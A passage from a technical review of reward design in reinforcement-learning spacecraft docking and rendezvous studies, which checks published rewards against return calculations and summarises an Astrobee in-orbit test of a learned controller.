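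The results in the last column can't be used to rank the rewards, because the tasks range from the final 10 m of a docking to a flight of four and a half years. Even within one study, the same reward led to opposite results. Hamilton and colleagues had some policies choose from five thrust levels, and the reported success rate was 0% when the maximum thrust was 1 newton and 100% when it was 0.1 newtons.

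Those percentages are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and average the rest. When each test either succeeds or fails, this exaggerates the differences. A reported 84% corresponds to success in about 67% of all tests, and 57% to about 54%. A reported 100% means only that at least three quarters of the tests succeeded, and 0% means that at most a quarter did.

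None of the four studies retrains its policies with one reward term removed. The comparison can therefore show which designs break a rule and whether their policies worked anyway, but not whether a particular term made them work.

The older docking study in the last row separates the effect of the reward from the effect of training. It used a conventional optimiser to find two paths, one that scores best on the guiding terms of its reward and one that minimises control effort. The trained policy and the best-scoring path both used about eight times as much torque as the minimum-effort path. The extra torque therefore came from the reward, and more training would not have removed it.

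### A penalty for every second of docking

With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever in the 2024 docking task has the same return as crashing immediately. Hovering is better at lower factors and worse at higher ones. The 2024 paper does not state its discount factor, but Hamilton and colleagues used 0.988633 with the same training algorithm in their 2022 study. At that value, hovering forever has a return of −0.88, slightly better than an immediate crash.

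A craft 125 m away cannot crash immediately, so comparing complete behaviours is a better test of the reward. The returns below are calculated from the published reward and do not appear in the paper. They assume a straight path with no orbital drift and a maximum thrust of 1 newton. The craft starts at rest, except in the two steady approaches, where it starts at its approach speed.

| Behaviour from 125 m | Steps | Undiscounted return | Discounted at 0.988633 |
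|---|---|---|---|
| Dock as fast as possible, ignoring the speed limit | 74 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dock at the speed limit | 380 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Dock at a steady 0.08 m/s | 1,500 | −13.0 | −0.8 |
| Hover until the time limit | 2,000 | −20.0 | −0.9 |
| Dive at full thrust and crash | 53 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

With discounting, every docking scores higher than the crash, though the slow docking barely scores higher than hovering. Without discounting, the crash scores higher than a docking within the speed limit, because a 380-second approach loses 3.8 for time and the rewards for docking and crashing differ by only 2. Raising the discount factor towards 1 to make the bonus count from further away would therefore move training towards the undiscounted ranking.

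The speeding penalty is also too weak to enforce the limit. For each metre per second over the limit, it is a tenth of the 2022 penalty, and it lacks the fixed 0.1 that the 2022 version adds at every step over the limit. The fastest docking reaches about 3 m/s and still has the highest return in both columns.

The policies trained with continuous thrust never exceeded the speed limit in the reported averages. They took about 1,500 steps to arrive with a maximum thrust of 0.1 newtons and 1,780 with 1 newton, although the speed limit alone would have allowed them to arrive in about 380.

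One possible reason is that the policies were not trained on the published reward. With three thrust levels and a maximum of 1 newton, the average test lasted all 2,000 steps, so the time penalty alone should have totalled 20, but the reported total reward was +0.69. Policies that docked scored up to about 2.2, close to the sum of the bonus and the approach reward. Either only the evaluation left out the time penalty, or training did too. If training left it out, the reward did not directly favor faster docking.

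Fuel use raises the same doubt. Policies with 51 thrust levels and a maximum thrust of 1 newton used an average of 391 m/s of delta-v. The stated penalty for that is 3.9, yet their reported total reward was 1.79. Policies with continuous thrust used 12 to 13 m/s. Hamilton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how easily a policy can choose zero thrust. A policy that chooses at random on three axes picks zero thrust on all three about once in 27 steps if it has three thrust levels, and about once in a million steps if it has 101.

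### From orbit matching to docking

*From Orbit Matching to Docking* divides the rendezvous into orbit matching, three approach stages and docking, each with its own reward. At long range, it rewards the reduction in error at each step, partly to avoid creating an incentive to end the episode quickly.

The far-range and mid-range rewards easily pass the early-failure test. The controller receives 1 for every 50 m of approach and a time penalty of 0.1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the time penalty totals at most 10, while the penalty for failure is 100. The paper calls the progress terms potential-based, but they omit the discount factor, so the guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged holds only approximately.

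The close-range and docking rewards again penalise distance at every step. The penalty is 0.1 per metre, or 10 per step at 100 m. Hovering there forever would give a discounted total of −1,000, but the penalty for failure is only 100, a tenth of what the rule for early failure requires.

The controller nevertheless succeeded in all 1,000 tests, probably because the task offers no quick way to fail. An episode fails if the craft goes too far away, uses up its delta-v or runs out of time, but the paper does not list collision as a failure condition. From 100 m, a craft thrusting along one axis needs about 89 seconds to reach the 300 m boundary, and the distance penalty grows all the way. Leaving has a return of about −1,050, compared with −1,000 for hovering and −380 for a fast approach that stops at 10 m. These estimates assume that the craft stays within the permitted approach angle and that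 the distance penalty applies everywhere. Adding realistic collisions would create a faster way to fail, close to the target, so the failure penalty would need rechecking.

In the docking stage, the paper multiplies the failure penalty by five. The distance penalty at 10 m is 1 per step, so hovering there for ever returns −100, the same as an immediate failure without the multiplier. With the multiplier, an immediate failure returns −500. However, the quickest failure available to the craft is to fire its thrusters back and forth until it has used its 20 m/s of delta-v, which takes at least 231 steps. This returns about −110 without the multiplier and about −150 with it, so hovering is slightly better even without the multiplier, which only widens the gap.

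The approach-angle penalty is a stronger reason for the extra weight. If the paper measures this angle in radians, a craft 60° off the approach axis loses another 2.7 per step. Hovering there forever would give a total reward of about −370, so without the extra weight on failure, failing would score far better than staying.

The penalty of 500 does almost nothing to discourage a timeout, because discounting over 900 steps reduces its value at the start of the episode to 0.06. As printed, the distance penalty also stops beyond a threshold that the paper does not specify. A craft that retreated past that threshold and waited would lose very little, although the trained controller did not do this.

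The docking controller moved very slowly. When the five controllers ran in a fixed order, docking took 815 steps on average, although the distance penalty strongly favours speed. A straight approach from 10 m to the 1 m docking distance at a steady 0.1 m/s, the maximum docking speed, takes 90 steps and returns about −2. Covering the same distance at a steady speed over 815 steps returns about −90. The published reward therefore does not explain the slow approach, and a 100% success rate does not prove that training found the best policy.

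Another rule flags the orbit-matching reward, which gives 10 per step for being within the target distance, apparently 10 km, but only a single 100 for success. With a discount factor of 0.998, staying within that distance without finishing could earn about 1,500 over the 180 steps allowed. The physics of the task makes this reward safer than the formula suggests, because the craft would have to keep its relative speed above 50 m/s to avoid finishing. At that speed, with control steps about 17 minutes long, it would usually be far outside the 10 km zone by the next step.

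Orbit matching succeeded in 97.0% of tests, and every other stage succeeded in 100%. Running the five controllers in a fixed order completed the full sequence in 97.0% of tests. Adding a sixth learned controller to choose among the five raised this to 99.4%, with almost the same delta-v. Unlike the fixed order, it could return to an earlier stage when an approach went wrong.

#### Comparing two approaches from about 100 m

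The close-range stage is similar enough to the 2024 docking task for a rough comparison. Both start about 100 m away and end within 10 m at less than 0.2 m/s, although the close-range stage also restricts the approach angle. In both rewards, the penalty for using 1 m/s of delta-v is 1% of the success bonus. The penalty for each step spent at 100 m is 10% of the bonus in the close-range stage, but only 1% in the 2024 reward.

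The close-range controller used a median of 2.7 m/s of delta-v in its own tests and took three to four minutes on average in the full sequence. The continuous-thrust policies in the 2024 study used more than four times as much delta-v and took about 25 to 30 minutes. Hamilton and colleagues add up delta-v on each axis separately, but this accounts for a factor of at most 1.7. The stronger distance penalty may explain the faster approach, but the two studies also differ in thrust limits and simulated physics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

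### Matching speed too far from the target

Holt and colleagues describe a sequence of failed rewards and the correction for each. Their basic task is to reach a target with both a small position error $e_r$ and a small velocity error $e_v$. The first reward subtracted the two errors at the end of the flight:

$$r=-e_r-e_v$$

From experience, they report that this often produced a craft that matched the target's velocity while still far away from it. The balance between the two errors also depended on the units. They next measured each error as a multiple of its tolerance and took logarithms. If the position error is $m_r$ times its tolerance and the velocity error is $m_v$ times its tolerance, the second reward is

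$$r=-\log\max(m_r,1)-\log\max(m_v,1)$$

The logarithm keeps distant failures from producing enormous penalties, and the maximum removes any reward for accuracy beyond the tolerance. The local optimum remained, however, because a policy could still earn reward by correcting its velocity alone. The third version therefore loosened the velocity tolerance in proportion to the position error:

$$r=-\log\max(m_r,1)-\log\max\left(\frac{m_v}{m_r},1\right)$$

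While the craft is outside the position tolerance, this expression simplifies to minus the logarithm of whichever error is larger relative to its tolerance, so reducing the other error does not increase the reward.

Suppose one flight ends at 100 times the position tolerance with its velocity just within tolerance, and another ends at 10 times the position tolerance and 20 times the velocity tolerance. Under the second reward, the flights score −4.6 and −5.3, so the one that ended farther away scores higher. Under the third, they score −4.6 and −3.0, so the one that ended closer scores higher.

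The printed formula has a small flaw inside the position tolerance, where it makes the velocity tolerance stricter. At half the permitted position error, it penalizes a craft whose velocity error is more than half the permitted value, even if both errors are within tolerance. This does not matter in the interplanetary tasks, because the flight ends as soon as the craft reaches the position tolerance.

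#### Putting error and fuel in the same unit

Another problem in missions that minimise fuel was that the error and fuel terms conflicted. When the policy struggled to reach the target, the error term encouraged it to use more fuel, which the fuel term then penalised. Holt and colleagues report that the policy swung between reducing error and saving fuel during training.

They replaced the error term with an estimate of the delta-v needed to complete the trip. The estimate comes from a *Lambert arc*, a coasting path that joins two positions in a given time, with a short burn at each end. The reward then measures fuel already used and fuel still needed in the same unit. If a burn requires more delta-v than the thrusters could deliver in the time available, a logarithmic factor raises the penalty. The factor is 3.3 when the burn requires ten times the available delta-v.

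Holt and colleagues say that this reduced the swings and helped most on the flight to Mars and the comet landing. They give no results with the earlier rewards, so the only support for each correction is their account and the algebra. The Mars result does fit the design. The trained policy used 23 kg more fuel than the optimal path to the edge of Mars's gravitational influence, but arrived with a velocity error of 380 m/s instead of 962 m/s, which they attribute to the penalty for delta-v still needed.

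#### Rewards that do not depend on the number of steps

All these rewards arrive at the end of the flight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward keeps 55% of its value if the flight is divided into 60 steps, but 0.24% if the same flight is divided into 600. Holt and colleagues avoid this by spreading the time or fuel term over the flight in proportion to the length of each step. They leave the error term at the end and discount neither term. Halfway through a flight, the remaining return is the full error term plus half of the time or fuel term.

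The reward has no success bonus, so it does not change abruptly at the tolerance. In the version that minimises time, missing the tolerance by 10% lowers the reward by 0.095, as much as lengthening the flight by 9.5% of the reference time. A policy could therefore gain by accepting that miss if it saved more time than this. A mission with a strict tolerance would need a success bonus or a steeper penalty.

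Holt and colleagues tested the four trained policies with errors in starting position, navigation and thrust. The policies met both tolerances in 74.5% to 100% of flights, depending on the mission and the type of error. Networks trained to imitate optimal flights usually came closer to the optimum when there were no disturbances, but in some tests with disturbances they never met both tolerances.

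### A rendezvous with no terminal reward

The low-thrust study gives no bonus for success and no penalty for failure. At each 800-second step, the controller loses reward for the difference between its orbit and the target's, for the angle between the two satellites along the orbit, and for thrust. Because all three terms are negative, the controller has an incentive to end the episode, as in the early failures described above. The paper describes no failure that ends an episode early, so here the incentive favors completing the rendezvous, which is the only way to stop the penalties before the time limit.

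The shaping term gives 10 times the reduction in error at each step. According to the paper, this weight was chosen by experiment so that the shaping reward would match the size of the tracking penalty. In one of its test cases, the satellites start about 59° (1.04 radians) apart, and the rendezvous takes about 359 steps. If that angle shrinks steadily, the tracking penalty for it totals about 186 without discounting, while the shaping reward for removing it totals 10.4, about one-eighteenth as much.

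The shaping weight also has little effect on which policy is best. The shaping term leaves out the discount factor, so it is equivalent to exact potential-based shaping plus an extra penalty of $(1-0.995)\times10$, or 0.05, per unit of error. This adds 5% to the existing angle penalty of 1 per radian and 0.5% to the existing penalty of 10 per unit for the other orbital errors. The shaping term must therefore mainly help the critic early in training.

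The lack of a success bonus could make the final approach hard to learn. At this altitude, being 100 m ahead of or behind the target corresponds to an angle of about 0.000015 radians. After discounting, the total penalty for staying there forever would be about 0.003, while the penalty from the opening error of 59° is about 110. A critic with an error of only 0.1% on the larger penalty could not detect the smaller one.

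The test results show limited precision. The researchers ran 500 tests with navigation errors and more detailed physics than in training. The success rate was 100% with a position tolerance of 300 m, 99.4% with 200 m and 88.4% with 100 m. When the thrusters also had to shut down in the Earth's shadow, the rates fell to 98.0%, 94.8% and 76.2%. The velocity tolerance was 10 m/s throughout, so a separate controller would have to handle docking. According to the paper, the experiments do not show whether the remaining error comes from the reward, the network or the long control steps.

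Its one ablation kept the same reward but removed the curriculum, which starts with similar orbits and gradually makes them more different. On the test case above, the policy trained without the curriculum took 337 hours instead of 80, used more than four times as much propellant and finished 450 m away instead of 141 m.

### Tests on hardware and in orbit

All four studies report results from simulation only. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* reports that Hovell and Ulrich had earlier tested a learned guidance policy successfully on hardware moving in two dimensions on a granite surface.

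*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learned controller in space on 27 May 2025, which the team believes was the first for a free-flying robot. The robot was Astrobee, a NASA cube about 30 cm wide that uses electric fans to move through the air inside the International Space Station. The controller, a policy trained with PPO, sent force and torque commands to Astrobee's existing propulsion software.

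In about seven minutes, the robot left its dock, made several short moves and turns, and tried twice to dock again. The first attempt failed. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position. When the position error exceeded a preset limit, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

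The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller in ground simulations. When leaving the dock in flight, it was also less accurate than a simulation of that controller, but it stayed within the permitted error. The test shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a real free-flying robot over distances of about half a metre. It provides little evidence about docking two spacecraft with thrusters, where a mistake could damage both.

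Chapin and colleagues describe the reward only in words, as points for reducing errors in position and orientation and penalties for moving fast. They mention no success bonus or crash penalty. The training simulation contained only the robot, so the policy could not learn from collisions. During the failed docking, the error threshold and the standard controller protected the robot.
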